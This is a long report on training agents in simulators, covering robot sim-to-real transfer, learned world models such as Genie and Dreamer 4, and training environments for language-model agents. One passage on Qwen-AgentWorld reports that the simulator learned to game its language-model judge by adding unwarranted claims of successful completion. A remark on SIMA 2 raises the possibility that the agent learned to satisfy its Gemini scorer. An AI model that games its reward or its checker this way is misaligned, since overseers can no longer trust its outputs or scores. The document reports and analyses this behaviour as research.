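In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) found a stronger case of this. They wanted Spot, a four-legged robot, to walk to a given point in an office lobby that was not part of its training. They compared two ways of simulating its movement. In the detailed version, a physics engine calculated the forces on the robot's legs and body 240 times a second. In the crude version, the program moved the robot once a second, without using its legs, to wherever its chosen speed and direction would have taken it, unless something was in the way.

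Policies trained in the crude simulation reached the goal in all 15 of their real runs. Policies trained in two detailed simulations, also tested in 15 real runs each, succeeded 40% and 67% of the time. The policies from the detailed simulations often got stuck near obstacles and tended to choose low speeds.

Truong and colleagues offer two explanations. The crude simulation ran faster and supplied ten times as much experience in less than half the time. Policies trained in the detailed simulations also adapted too closely to the way the simulated legs moved. When the researchers moved policies for a smaller robot from one detailed simulator to another, the policies' success rate fell from 50% to 22%, although both simulators used the same physics engine. The comparison between crude and detailed simulations doesn't show how much each factor contributed, since the policies differed in both.

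The crude simulation worked because the policy only had to choose a direction and a speed. Spot's manufacturer had already built a controller that moves the legs, so the policy never had to learn to walk. Truong and colleagues accept that walking and delicate work with the fingers need accurate physics. A little real data helped even with navigation. They measured the difference between Spot's requested and actual speed 6,000 times and added similar errors to the crude simulation, which made the robot's real routes about 5% more efficient.

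### Searching real homes

Truong's robot used only depth measurements, which look fairly similar in simulation and reality. Colour images are much harder to simulate accurately. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2022), Gervet, Chintala and colleagues sent a wheeled robot into six homes it had never seen to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed. They tested each method with ten searches in each home.

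The end-to-end method used a single policy network to turn camera input into movements. The modular method used one network to label the objects in each image and a program to place them on an overhead map of the home. A policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulated homes then chose where on the map to look next, and an ordinary route planner drove the robot there.

The modular method succeeded in 81% of searches in simulation and 90% in the real homes. Gervet and colleagues report that the end-to-end method fell from 77% to 23%, but these two figures come from different versions of it. They had first tried four versions in one real home:

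| Version | Success in simulation | Success in one real home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 0 of 10 |
| 2 | 71% | 0 of 10 |
| 3 | 61% | 1 of 10 |
| 4 | 48% | 3 of 10 |

The researchers tested the fourth version in all six homes, so the fair comparison is between its 48% in simulation and its 23% in the homes. That fall is smaller but still large. The table is more worrying, because a researcher who could test only in simulation would have chosen the first version.

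The modular method transferred well mainly because a map of a simulated home looks much like a map of a real one. Its labelling network had also been trained on real photographs, which mattered because a network trained on simulated images lost more than three-quarters of its accuracy on real ones. A classical method, which used the same kind of map but always explored the nearest unknown area, found its object in 80% of the real-world searches. Most of the modular method's success therefore came from components that were not trained in simulation.

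Even for the modular method, the simulator poorly predicted what would go wrong in the real world. More than half of the method's failures in simulation came from mislabelled objects, often because a faulty scan had made them unrecognisable. None of its six real-world failures had this cause. Five came from depth camera errors caused by mirrors and television screens, which the simulator did not reproduce because it modelled the camera as perfect.

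### What transferred by 2025 and 2026

Walking is one of the clearest successes of training in simulation. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors have produced very robust four-legged walking over difficult ground and, more recently, control of two-legged robots. Drones with policies trained in simulation have also beaten human champions at racing. These tasks suit simulation because the robot can rely largely on its sense of its own movement, and a walking robot can usually recover from a small slip. Controlling a humanoid's whole body is harder when its arms also have work to do, because the robot must balance while dealing with the contact problems of handling objects.

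Robots trained in simulation have also progressed from reaching for and rearranging objects on a table to assembling parts and handling objects with several fingers. But Aljalbout and colleagues still list contact, soft objects, differences between materials and realistic images among the main unsolved problems. The tasks that transfer least reliably combine several of these problems. Sorting laundry, for example, involves soft objects, constant contact and recognition by sight.

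Many of these policies trained without any real experience of their own, but they may still have relied on real data. Aljalbout and colleagues report that matching the simulator to measurements of the robot has repeatedly been crucial for walking, flying and handling objects. The table shows what the experiments in this section took from the real world.

| Task | What came from the real world |
|---|---|
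| Pushing a puck | Little beyond a model of the arm |
| Turning a cube | Recordings of the hand's movements |
| Walking to a point | Scans of real buildings and a finished walking controller |
| Finding objects in homes | Scans of real homes and labelled photographs |

For tasks that simulators handle badly, researchers can train one policy on simulated and real data together, a method called co-training that Aljalbout and colleagues count among those that have worked. The simulated data supply quantity, and the real data cover what the simulator gets wrong. If the real data are recordings of a person steering the robot, as they often are, the policy no longer learns from scratch. Researchers can also scan a real scene and turn it into a simulation before the robot acts. These simulations now reproduce shapes and appearances well, but working out from images how drawers and doors move is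 still unreliable.

### Crude physics and Christiano's claim

In these experiments, a simulator's errors hurt performance when success depended on the detail that was wrong. Incorrectly simulated collisions badly hurt the navigation agents' performance because their routes ran along walls. Missing leg physics did not hurt a policy that never controlled the legs. Unrealistic images severely hurt the performance of a network that acted on them directly, but not that of a policy that received only a map.

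Akkaya and colleagues tested what they could read from the memory of the cube-turning hand's policy after a few seconds of handling. They could tell whether the cube was larger or smaller than average more than 80% of the time, but whether it was heavier or lighter only 50% to 60% of the time, little better than guessing. The policy for turning a block, which tossed the block about, stored more information about weight, so each policy had learned the physical facts that its way of doing the task required.

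Christiano claimed that made-up physics would be good enough for intelligence to evolve, because agents could learn made-up rules just as well as real ones. Robot experiments instead test whether a skill learned in one world works in another. The agents that slid along walls were good at moving around the Habitat simulator, so their failure in a real room doesn't refute his claim.

No cube in OpenAI's simulator behaved exactly like the real one, and the simulated gravity was usually wrong, but training on many inaccurate versions produced a policy that could adjust to the real cube. More general learners may also be able to adjust to the real world after training in inaccurate simulations, as long as the rules of their first environment vary.

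But sliding along walls also shows that inaccurate physics can make a task easier, a problem that Christiano's example of breaking branches leaves out. An ape can still learn to judge branches if a made-up formula determines when they break, but it would have no reason to learn this if it drifted safely to the ground whenever it fell. Similarly, Habitat's agents didn't have to learn to steer cleanly round corners because they could slide along the walls. Crude physics is harmless to learning only if the problems stay just as hard, and a designer may not discover that they have become easier until an agent has exploited the mistake.

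### From one skill to many

Aljalbout and colleagues' general recipe for transfer begins with a simulation that represents every variable relevant to the task and ends with testing the policy on the real robot, adjusting the simulator and training again. This is practical for a single skill. Engineers who want a robot to walk know that feet slip and motors lag, and they learn from a failed test what they left out of the simulation.

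Nobody can list all the variables relevant to general competence, because the list would have to cover tasks that nobody has thought of yet. Randomisation doesn't solve this problem. It can vary the friction of a door handle from 0.1 to 5, but it can't add a handle to a simulator that has none. Repeated tests on real robots don't scale well either. Kadian and colleagues needed 40.5 hours of robot time to compare nine policies on one task in one room.

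OpenAI's team used the same robot hand and physics engine for the block and the cube, but trained a separate policy for each. A hundred such policies, each with its own carefully adjusted simulator, would show that people can identify what matters for a hundred tasks, but not that an agent trained in any one of those simulators could learn another task.

The robot experiments also provide less evidence about variety than about fidelity. Peng's simulator had 95 adjustable parameters but only one task. The navigation policies were exposed to a wide range of surroundings, including over 1,000 building interiors in Truong's case, but the researchers scanned these from real buildings that architects had already designed and residents had already furnished.

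## Simulators learned from real-world video

A scan of a building records its shape and colours, but a video also records events, such as doors swinging, kettles boiling and people stepping round one another. A neural network trained on enough video can learn to predict such events without anyone writing rules for them. Google DeepMind (2024) said that a shortage of rich and diverse environments had traditionally held back the training of more general agents, and presented its learned simulator Genie 2 as a remedy. Ngo had predicted a similar bottleneck four years earlier.

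### From recorded frames to a playable world

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that practised Minecraft inside a simulator trained on 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid players. The recordings are of a game, but the method is the same for video of the physical world.

Suppose the player is chopping down a tree. The simulator produces what comes next in four steps:

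1. A network called the tokenizer compresses the current frame. A frame of 640 by 360 pixels in three colours takes about 690,000 numbers, and the tokenizer reduces it to 256 tokens, each a short list of numbers. It learns to do this by reconstructing images from which the researchers have hidden up to 90% of the patches.
2. The simulator receives the player's action, in this case holding down the mouse button. The researchers had a record of every key press and mouse movement. Web videos come without one, so OpenAI trained a network to guess the actions in 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the pictures alone.
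3. A second network, the dynamics model, predicts the tokens of the next frame from recent frames and actions. It starts from random noise and cleans it up in four passes.
4. The simulator adds the predicted frame to its history and uses it to predict the one after.

To train the dynamics model, the researchers mix the true tokens z₁ with noise z₀ to get (1 − τ)z₀ + τz₁, where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise), and adjust the network until it recovers z₁ well. The network predicts that a tree will yield a block of wood because that usually happened in the recordings, not because anyone wrote a rule for it.

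### How small errors grow

The fourth step causes trouble, because every later prediction rests on earlier ones. Let eₜ be the error in frame t. Suppose that the network adds a new error ε at each frame and multiplies the existing error by k:

eₜ₊₁ = keₜ + ε.

If the first frame is perfect, the error after t frames is ε(kᵗ − 1)/(k − 1), or tε when k is 1. The table gives the result at 20 frames per second.

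| k | Error after 10 seconds | Error after 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 87ε | 100ε |
| 1 | 200ε | 1,200ε |
| 1.01 | 632ε | 15 million ε |

In practice, the last figure would level off because the error in a picture has a limit, but the scene would have become incoherent long before then. The size of new errors therefore matters less than whether the network corrects or magnifies old ones.

Hafner and colleagues trained their dynamics model on histories with added noise, which taught it to predict well from slightly faulty frames. They also had it predict clean tokens directly, whereas the more common method predicts the direction from the noise to the clean tokens, which leaves fine-grained errors that build up. On a measure of distance from real footage, their method scored 57 on 20-second videos and the common method scored 124.

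The simulator can also lose information. Dreamer 4's simulator uses only the last 9.6 seconds, so if the player looks away from a house for longer than that and then turns back, the simulator generates the view with no record of the house. Items the player is carrying sometimes change too.

### Consequences and habits

A simulator for training agents has to show what an action causes, which may differ from what usually follows it. Hafner and colleagues tested this by having a person attempt 16 tasks, such as digging a pit, building a wall and riding a boat, inside several learned simulators of Minecraft. The person completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4's simulator and five in the better version of the rival Oasis.

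In Oasis, after the player placed a few blocks, large structures appeared that the player had never built. Oasis had presumably learned that people who place a few blocks tend to go on building. An agent trained in Oasis might learn that placing a few blocks is enough to get a house.

A simulator can get most of the benefit of recorded actions from a small fraction of them. Hafner and colleagues trained simulators on 2,541 hours of Minecraft video but included the players' actions for only part of it. On two measures of picture accuracy, 100 hours of actions gave 85% and 100% of the improvement that came from having all of them. Ten hours gave 53% and 75%. If the same holds for scenes more varied than Minecraft, a simulator could learn mostly from web video without recorded actions.

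### Dreamer 4's diamonds

To get a diamond in Minecraft, a player has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and then iron, and dig deep underground. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

Dreamer 4 first learned to copy the human players, and to predict rewards from events marked in the recordings. It then practised by reinforcement learning inside the simulator. Each practice run began at a recorded moment, the simulator continued the scene according to the agent's actions, and the reward predictor scored the result. The researchers penalised the agent for straying far from the copied behaviour. They also avoided training the simulator on clips chosen because they showed success, which might have made it predict success too readily.

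The agent never learned from the actual game, so playing it tested whether its skills would transfer. In 1,000 one-hour games, each in a new random world, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of games, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. A fixed list of prompts set which item it pursued next.

Finding seven diamonds in 1,000 hours is poor by human standards, but no earlier agent had found one by learning only from recordings. The practice also improved on copying at every stage, most of all for the items that were hardest to get. An agent built on Gemma 3, a model pretrained on far more data, copied the same players and made an iron pickaxe in only 11% of games.

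In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the earlier agent Dreamer 3 played Minecraft from scratch, without human recordings, and learned a simulator from its own play. It found diamonds in every training run within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. It had simplified commands for making tools, so the two results are not directly comparable. But Dreamer 3 shows that an agent learning from scratch can use a learned simulator. The simulator gave the agent more practice per hour of play, but the variety still came from Minecraft, which people had programmed.

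### Darwin-complete environments

Clune proposed in 2019 that neural networks generate the training worlds, to get beyond the narrow range of POET's obstacle courses. He called a way of encoding environments "Darwin Complete" if it can express every possible learning environment.

He proposed a network that generates everything the agent observes. In theory, networks that carry a memory from one step to the next can perform any computation, given enough memory and time. They could therefore simulate any world that a computer can, including sounds, smells and opponents.

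In an early experiment, Clune and his colleagues trained such a generator to make images for teaching a second network to read handwritten digits. The images were unrecognisable to people, yet the second network learned four times faster from them than from real digits. Training material can evidently be useful without being realistic. The researchers could improve this generator by testing the second network on real digits, but Clune admitted that he had no such test for an open-ended generator of worlds.

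*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) claims that Genie has realised Clune's goal of a universal simulator. This confuses what a network could express with what it has learned. A general programming language can express any video game, but someone still has to write each one. Similarly, some setting of a large network's parameters might simulate a chemistry laboratory correctly, but training has to find that setting, and training on video favours settings that reproduce what the videos show.

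A finished simulator is also limited in what it can represent. Genie 3 has a visual memory of about a minute, so it can't reliably keep a door locked for an hour while the agent is elsewhere. A person could program that rule into a hand-built game in a few minutes.

A better reason to see Genie as a step towards Clune's plan is that it narrows the range of worlds to search. Clune worried that a generator able to express anything would have too many possible worlds to search. He suggested restricting it to worlds with our physics or drawing on real data such as online videos, and Genie does the latter. Training on video limits the network to worlds that look and behave somewhat like ours. This makes the search manageable, but it also makes the variety of the worlds depend on the variety of the videos.

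### What Genie 3 and Genie 4 can simulate

Genie 3 turns a written description into a world that a user can move through at 24 frames per second. Users can also type in changes, such as a new character or a storm. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, list its main limits:

- It supports a few minutes of continuous interaction, not hours.
- An agent can perform only a narrow range of actions itself. Typed changes can do more, but they are not necessarily the agent's own actions.
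- Simulating several independent agents in the same world is still a research problem.
- It can't reproduce real places with perfect geographic accuracy.
- Written text is often legible only if the user included it in the description.

The limits on actions and on other agents matter most for general competence. Hafner and colleagues note that Genie 3 accepts only camera movements and one all-purpose "interact" button. It might show an axe wedged under a door, but an agent has no command for wedging it there. Ngo's complaint about objects in video games therefore applies to Genie 3, even though nobody wrote its rules by hand. Genie 3 also lacks several independent agents, so it can't host the kind of population Christiano's argument relies on.

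Learned simulators have been staying consistent for longer. Genie 2 could keep a world consistent for up to a minute, but most of its published examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds, according to PC Gamer's *Google is back at it with AI*. Genie 4, which DeepMind released to a small group of testers on 27 October 2026, keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* calls this double its predecessor's limit. The comparison is apparently with Genie 3's one-minute visual memory, since DeepMind had described Genie 3's worlds as largely consistent for several minutes.

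Genie 4 adds sound, better collisions, and people who move and talk in response to events. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, the model relies on the company's Gemini models to keep scenes realistic and coherent. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026) reports that in one arrangement, a Gemini model monitors the scene, divides a task into steps and checks that each has happened. This may make long sequences of events more reliable, but it also brings in more knowledge from human text and images.

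TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* reports that details still drift and that objects abruptly change or vanish. It also warns that a ball can roll down a hill convincingly without the model having captured any physics. For training, the model must also respond correctly when an agent does something unusual to the ball, and a convincing demonstration doesn't show whether it will.

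It also remains unclear whether Genie 4's talking characters can stand in for other learning agents. A character may react sensibly to a trick, but unlike an opponent in self-play, it isn't being trained itself, so it doesn't learn to counter the trick.

### SIMA 2 practises inside Genie 3

SIMA 2 plays three-dimensional games from the screen image, using a virtual keyboard and mouse. The SIMA Team started from Gemini Flash-Lite, a pretrained model that handles text and images. On its own, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the tasks in the games used for training. The team trained it further, mostly on recordings of people playing games, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks suggested by people.

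The team then let SIMA 2 practise in Genie 3. They divided the generated worlds into urban scenes for training and natural scenes for testing. Most tasks were about finding the way to something, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop or, in the test, a red mushroom. The procedure was a loop:

1. SIMA 2 attempted a task in a generated city scene.
2. A separate Gemini model watched the video of the attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, with points for completing the task and for not wasting actions. The team counted 50 or more as a success.
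3. The team trained SIMA 2 on its own scored attempts and repeated the process.

SIMA 2 improved on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also scored higher than before on most of the tasks in natural scenes, where it had not practised. The team called this a first preliminary example of an agent learning inside a universal simulator.

The transfer from cities to countryside is encouraging because the surroundings looked quite different, though the skill was much the same. A Gemini model supplied the training scores and judged the improvement, so the agent may partly have learned to make videos that Gemini rates highly, although the team had adjusted the scoring instructions to match human preferences. The tests in natural scenes took place in Genie 3, so they don't show whether the practice helped outside it.

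The same loop worked in ASKA, a hand-built Viking game that SIMA 2 had never played. The agent initially succeeded on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but eventually scored above 50 points on all of them. The gains in Genie 3 may therefore owe more to Gemini's scoring and repeated practice than to anything special about a learned simulator. Genie could still supply new scenes without a game studio to build them. To measure how much that helps, the team could have one agent practice in Genie's worlds and another practice the same amount in existing games, then test both in a new game.

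### Driving

Driving suits learned simulators well because cars can record video and steering together, the driver has only a few controls, and the most important situations are too dangerous to stage. The driverless taxi company Waymo adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 to build a specialised driving simulator, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, which took this from Wikipedia.

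The article gives no evidence that Waymo's cars drive better because of the simulator. Its adoption shows only that the company expects it to be useful. To show an improvement, Waymo could compare how often driving systems developed with and without the simulator have collisions or make emergency stops on the road. Dreamer 4's result concerns a game, but it is more informative because Hafner and colleagues measured how simulated practice affected performance in the game itself.

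### Is this still learning from scratch?

The SIMA Team writes that its agent can learn new skills "from scratch in a new environment", meaning without new human demonstrations there. The table uses the stricter definition, which also rules out earlier human data and pretrained models.

| Agent | Where it practised | What it took from people | From scratch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 3 | Minecraft and a simulator learned from its own play | The game's rules | Yes |
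| Dreamer 4 | A simulator learned from recorded play | The recordings, which also supplied its first policy and its rewards | No |
| SIMA 2 | Games, then Genie 3 | Gemini's training data, recorded play, and the videos behind Genie | No |

An agent that started from random parameters and practised only in Genie's worlds would be harder to classify. The strict definition of learning from scratch excludes it because Genie is pretrained, but the agent would have seen no demonstrations and would have learned its policy entirely by trial and error. It would resemble the robots that trained in scans of real buildings, except that Genie generates events as well as places.

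Such an agent would need a great deal of practice, and learned simulators take a lot of computing power to run. Dreamer 4's simulator produces 21 frames per second on one powerful graphics processor, barely faster than the game itself. Matching OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of play in ten months would take more than 50,000 processors if each ran a single world, and fewer if each ran several. Starting from human behaviour, as Dreamer 4 and SIMA 2 do, avoids most of this practice, which gives developers a strong reason to give up learning from scratch even when they have a simulator.

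The source of such an agent's variety matters more to Shah's doubt than what we call the agent. A learned simulator avoids part of the difficulty of building a complex world by copying complexity that already exists. If it works, it will show that people can get enough variety into a simulator, but not that they could have done so without recording the real world.

### What the recordings leave out

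An agent in a learned simulator can still go beyond the recordings the simulator learned from in one way, by combining familiar events in a new order. Practising in its simulator made Dreamer 4 better and faster at getting iron tools than copying alone had. A user of Genie 3 can likewise ask for a combination nobody has filmed, such as a snowstorm in a sweet shop, and the result may be accurate enough to be useful if the model has learned about snow and shops separately.

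Hafner and colleagues also tested whether a simulator could learn what the controls do in one place and apply this in others. Besides its ordinary landscape of forests, deserts and oceans, Minecraft has two other realms, one filled with lava and red rock and the other with yellow blocks and black towers. The researchers trained a simulator on video of all three but gave it the players' actions only for the ordinary one. In the other two, it still achieved 76% and 80% of the gain in accuracy that came from having all the actions. But when the researchers also left out the videos of the lava realm, the simulator predicted scenes there poorly.

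Rules that were never triggered in the recordings pose a similar problem. In Minecraft, water poured over a pool of lava turns it into obsidian, a black stone. Suppose no recorded player had ever done this. An agent in the actual game could still discover it by accident, because the rule is in the game's code. A learned simulator would have to extrapolate from other footage, and it would probably show something plausible, such as steam or a puddle, which the agent would then learn as fact.

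This is a serious limitation for an agent meant to discover things. Although hand-built simulators contain only what somebody programmed, their rules can have consequences that surprise the programmers, as hide-and-seek showed. A learned simulator contains much that nobody had to program, but its predictions are least reliable where an agent does something new. An experiment in one reveals only what the network predicts, so it would be a poor place to learn how to make scientific discoveries about the real world.

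Video also leaves out some of what happens even in ordinary scenes, such as how hard the fingers press when a hand closes round a cup. It mostly shows what people choose to film, so it probably contains more finished meals than failed attempts to open a jar. DeepMind has said little about the videos used to train its models, and PC Gamer notes that it gave no details of those used for Genie 2. Without such details, it is hard to tell whether an apparently new world is original or a close copy of something in the training data, a problem that also arises with societies of language-model agents.

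Agents could fill these gaps by making their own recordings. Dreamer 3 learned its simulator from its own play, so whenever it tried something new in Minecraft, the result became training data. A robot could likewise try things no one has filmed and train its simulator on the results. But Minecraft could produce 1,400 hours of experience cheaply and safely, whereas robots would have to collect theirs in real time.

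## Language models: generality from human data, then simulated tasks

Human writing is also a recording of the real world, and training on it has produced the broadest AI systems so far. Developers then improve these systems by reinforcement learning in purpose-built environments, many of them simulated. This evidence is observational, because nobody has trained two otherwise identical systems of this size, one with human text and one without. Causes are therefore harder to separate here than in the experiments on CoinRun or Neural MMO, but language models are far more capable than any agent in those experiments.

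### What text supplied that games did not

A language model first learns to predict the next word of a text. Predicting the next word of a recipe may require knowing how long eggs take to set, while a proof may require algebra and a detective story may require remembering who had the key. This single task therefore calls for many different skills, and nobody had to design environments to teach them.

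In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) contrast the generality of language models with what they call the era of simulation, when reinforcement learning matched or beat people at backgammon, Go, poker, StarCraft II and Dota 2. Those agents never moved from closed problems with exactly defined rewards to the open-ended problems of the real world, while language models write poetry, solve physics problems and diagnose medical complaints. Their concession that human data produced this generality carries some weight, because both are leading advocates of learning from experience instead.

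Recent tests of agents show the same breadth. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports results on WideSearch, a set of 200 research tasks in more than 15 subject areas that require the agent to search the web and fill in a table. A Qwen model with 397 billion parameters scored 70 out of 100 for individual entries and 46 for whole rows, on a measure that penalises both wrong and missing answers. A much smaller Qwen model completed 32% of the tasks in Tool Decathlon, which covers 32 software applications and uses a program to check each result. These scores leave plenty of room for improvement, but an agent trained in XLand or Neural MMO could not read the instructions for these tasks.

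### Effective, but not shown to be necessary

This record shows that human data is an effective source of variety, but it can't show that human data is necessary. Human history suggests it isn't, since people invented writing without any existing text to learn from.

The comparison with learning from scratch is also uneven. Silver and Sutton report that researchers largely discarded reinforcement learning from experience once language models proved more general. Money, computers and talent went to language models instead. The lack of a broad system trained from scratch is therefore partly due to how little people have tried to build one and partly due to the difficulty of the task, and nobody knows how much each contributes.

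The success of text also doesn't count against Shah. Text is varied because billions of people lived in the real world, tried things and wrote some of them down. A model trained on their writing gets the products of that variety without needing to act in the world itself. GPT-3 made Shah and Ngo less worried about designing environments, but it relied on finding a rich source of data, which is different from building one.

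### Inside a training environment

After learning from text, a model practises on tasks. An environment for a language-model agent usually has four parts: a starting state, tools, a task and a checker. For an agent learning to repair software, the starting state is a folder of code with a fault in it. The tools let the agent read files, edit them and run commands. The task is a sentence such as "Dates before 1970 come out wrong; fix this." The checker is a set of tests that the agent can't see, which pass only if the dates come out right.

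The agent makes several attempts from the same starting state. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of such environments, describe a common way to learn from them, called group relative policy optimisation. It gives attempt i, with reward rᵢ, the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + δ),

where μ is the average reward of the group, σ is the standard deviation and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training then makes the actions in attempts with positive scores more likely and those in attempts with negative scores less likely. If two of eight attempts pass, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each success scores about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the agent learns nothing.

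With rewards of 0 and 1, σ² equals p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed, so a task is useful only while the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Rutherford and colleagues used the same quantity to choose levels for agents learning from scratch.

Learning from text first makes far more tasks useful in this sense. Suppose an agent can complete a task with one command of 20 characters. If it types at random from 95 characters, its chance of producing that command is about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if a million different commands would work, it would never receive a reward. A language model trained on millions of commands may succeed on its third attempt. A designer could give the random agent smaller rewards along the way, as OpenAI did in Dota, but would have to do so for every kind of task. An environment that is excellent practice for a language model may therefore be worthless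 for learning from scratch.

Software also weakens one of the original reasons for simulation, because an agent working on code can get real experience almost as easily as simulated experience. The folder of code sits on an actual computer, so its behaviour is exact, and thousands of copies can run at once. But people wrote the operating system, the programming language and the faulty program, so the agent still relies on variety that people supplied.

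### Making environments by the thousand

Building each environment by hand is slow, so developers increasingly automate the work. Li and colleagues distinguish symbolic synthesis, in which a program writes the environment as code, from neural synthesis, which uses a learned simulator. Code behaves the same way each time and allows exact checks. A learned simulator can stand in for things that are hard to program, such as the whole web, but its outputs may be inconsistent.

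To make a symbolic environment, a language model might write a small hotel-booking system, fill its database with guests and rooms, invent a request ("Move the Okafor family to adjoining rooms"), and write a program that checks the database afterwards. Another program confirms that the task is possible. Changing the names, dates and number of rooms produces a thousand more tasks.

As in XLand, the number of environments can overstate their variety. An agent that can search a table, change one row and leave the rest alone has most of what it needs to work in a simulated hotel, library or car-hire firm. Li and colleagues report that researchers have good ways to check whether an environment is correct, but have done much less work on measuring its diversity, complexity and fidelity. A developer can therefore be fairly sure that 10,000 environments work properly without knowing whether an agent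 would learn more from them than from 1,000.

The survey also finds existing environments poorly suited to several agents at once, so they offer little of the kind of complexity Christiano thought most important. Most contain one agent and a set of tools, with no opponent that improves as the agent does.

### A language model that plays the environment

Qwen-AgentWorld is a language model trained to do neural synthesis. The Qwen team collected more than ten million recorded interactions with seven kinds of environment: command lines, software projects, search engines, services that a model can call as tools, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. They first trained the model on these recordings and on texts about subjects such as law, medicine and finance, then used reinforcement learning to make its predictions more accurate.

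To run a simulation, the developer gives the model a written description of the environment, including the available actions and the starting state. The agent acts, and the model writes what the real system would have returned. One description specifies a computer with only 2 gigabytes of free disk space. If the agent tries to install a large software package there, the simulated download should reach 100% and the installation should then fail for lack of space. The developer can create this situation without filling a real disk.

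#### How closely it matches real systems

Zuo and colleagues compared Qwen-AgentWorld's predictions with 2,170 real responses. GPT-5.2, another language model, scored the predictions on five criteria, including factual accuracy and consistency with earlier events. Qwen-AgentWorld averaged 58.7 out of 100, barely ahead of the general-purpose GPT-5.4 at 58.3. It did best on software projects (68.5) and worst on search (37.8), probably because a program's output mostly follows from code that the simulator can read, while search results depend on what the web contains that day.

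During its own training, the simulator also learned to exploit the language model that judged it. It added claims to its predictions that an operation had completed successfully with every field filled in, because the judge gave such statements higher scores. The team countered this partly by basing a tenth of the reward on exact checks. When a language model is the checker in a simulated world, an agent can exploit it in the same way that agents in Habitat exploited physics that let them slide along walls.

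#### What agents learned inside it

The team trained agents inside Qwen-AgentWorld, then tested whether this simulated practice carried over to real systems. MCPMark has 127 multi-step tasks in services such as Notion, GitHub and databases. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Training | MCPMark | Tool Decathlon |
|---|---|---|
| None in simulation | 21.5 | 32.4 |
| In simulation, without control instructions | 24.6 | 31.5 |
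| In simulation, with control instructions | 33.8 | 36.1 |

The control instructions told the simulator to make tasks harder for the agent, for instance by returning occasional errors, splitting a result over several pages or leaving out a detail so that the agent had to ask again. They also specified the state the services should be in if the task succeeded. Zuo and colleagues conclude that simulation hardly worked in this setting without such guidance. Their comparison doesn't show whether the added difficulty or the added information mattered more. Even with the instructions, the agent did no better on the GitHub tasks than before.

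For searching, the team built 1,000 fictional worlds. They started from real documents, designed a database of 300 to 500 invented facts for each world, and used it to work out the right answers. One world has a 2029 ranking of smartphones by real brands, with models that don't exist. The agent can't answer from memory, so it has to search, and it can't learn a false fact about the present. After practice in these worlds, the smaller model's score for entries on WideSearch rose from 34.0 to 50.3. The 397-billion-parameter model, which had less room to improve, rose from 70.1 to 74.0.

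This is good evidence for part of Christiano's view. The simulator reproduces real search results poorly, and every important fact in the fictional worlds was false, yet agents learned to rephrase a query, compare sources and combine partial answers. Invented facts were good enough for practising search, just as Christiano thought invented physics would be good enough for practising how to judge branches. But these agents could already read and had already learned what a ranking is.

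#### Better than a live search engine?

Zuo and colleagues also trained the same smaller model with a live search engine. Over the first 60 steps, the agent trained in the fictional worlds reached 50.3 on WideSearch, while the agent trained with the live engine reached 45.6.

The agent trained with the simulated search engine may have done better because it learned to open more pages. Both agents started by opening about 2.5 full web pages per task. The simulated engine's summaries only hinted at what each page contained, so that agent learned to open four. The live engine's summaries often contained enough information, so the other agent cut down to 1.5. It may have missed details that the test required, though Zuo and colleagues don't report checking this. If it did, the simulation helped because its summaries were deliberately less informative than a real search engine's.

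But this doesn't prove that a simulated search engine is better than a real one. A developer could teach the model a similar lesson with real pages by shortening the live engine's summaries. Training the same model that way would show how much of the 4.7-point lead comes from the short summaries and how much from the invented worlds.

#### Where the detail comes from

The simulator needs a detailed description of the starting state. When the agent requests the contents of a folder, the simulator can return the list and keep it consistent if the description includes it. Otherwise the simulator has to make up the files, and may leave out one that the checker looks for. Zuo and colleagues call the starting state the bottleneck, and found that training helps less when the starting state lacks detail.

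In the simulated practice before the MCPMark and Tool Decathlon tests, those details came from recordings of Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro doing other tasks in real services. For another set of tasks, involving email, scheduling and files, the team expanded a small pool of real recordings into 4,000 simulated environments. Training in them raised the agent's scores on two tests by 4.3 and 7.1 points, while using a general-purpose Qwen model as the simulator produced almost no gain. So the simulator could usefully expand a set of real examples, but it needed those examples first.

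One result suggests wider transfer than the hide-and-seek tests did. The team trained a model only to predict the responses of environments, one at a time, with no tools and no task to complete. When they then used it as an agent, it completed 39.6% of command-line tasks, up from 33.3%, and improved on three tests of kinds absent from this training. Richens and colleagues had proved that a sufficiently competent agent must contain a model of its world. In this experiment, training a model to predict environments also made it a better agent. Hide-and-seek agents gained much less from their practice, but they had no earlier learning from text to build on.

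### Do simulators inherit their makers' concepts?

Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, doubt that systems trained on human descriptions can get beyond human ideas. They argue that a perfect imitator of human text sorts the world into the categories that people use. To find a better category, they say, it needs evidence that the new one matches something real, which it can get only by interacting with the world, not from text alone.

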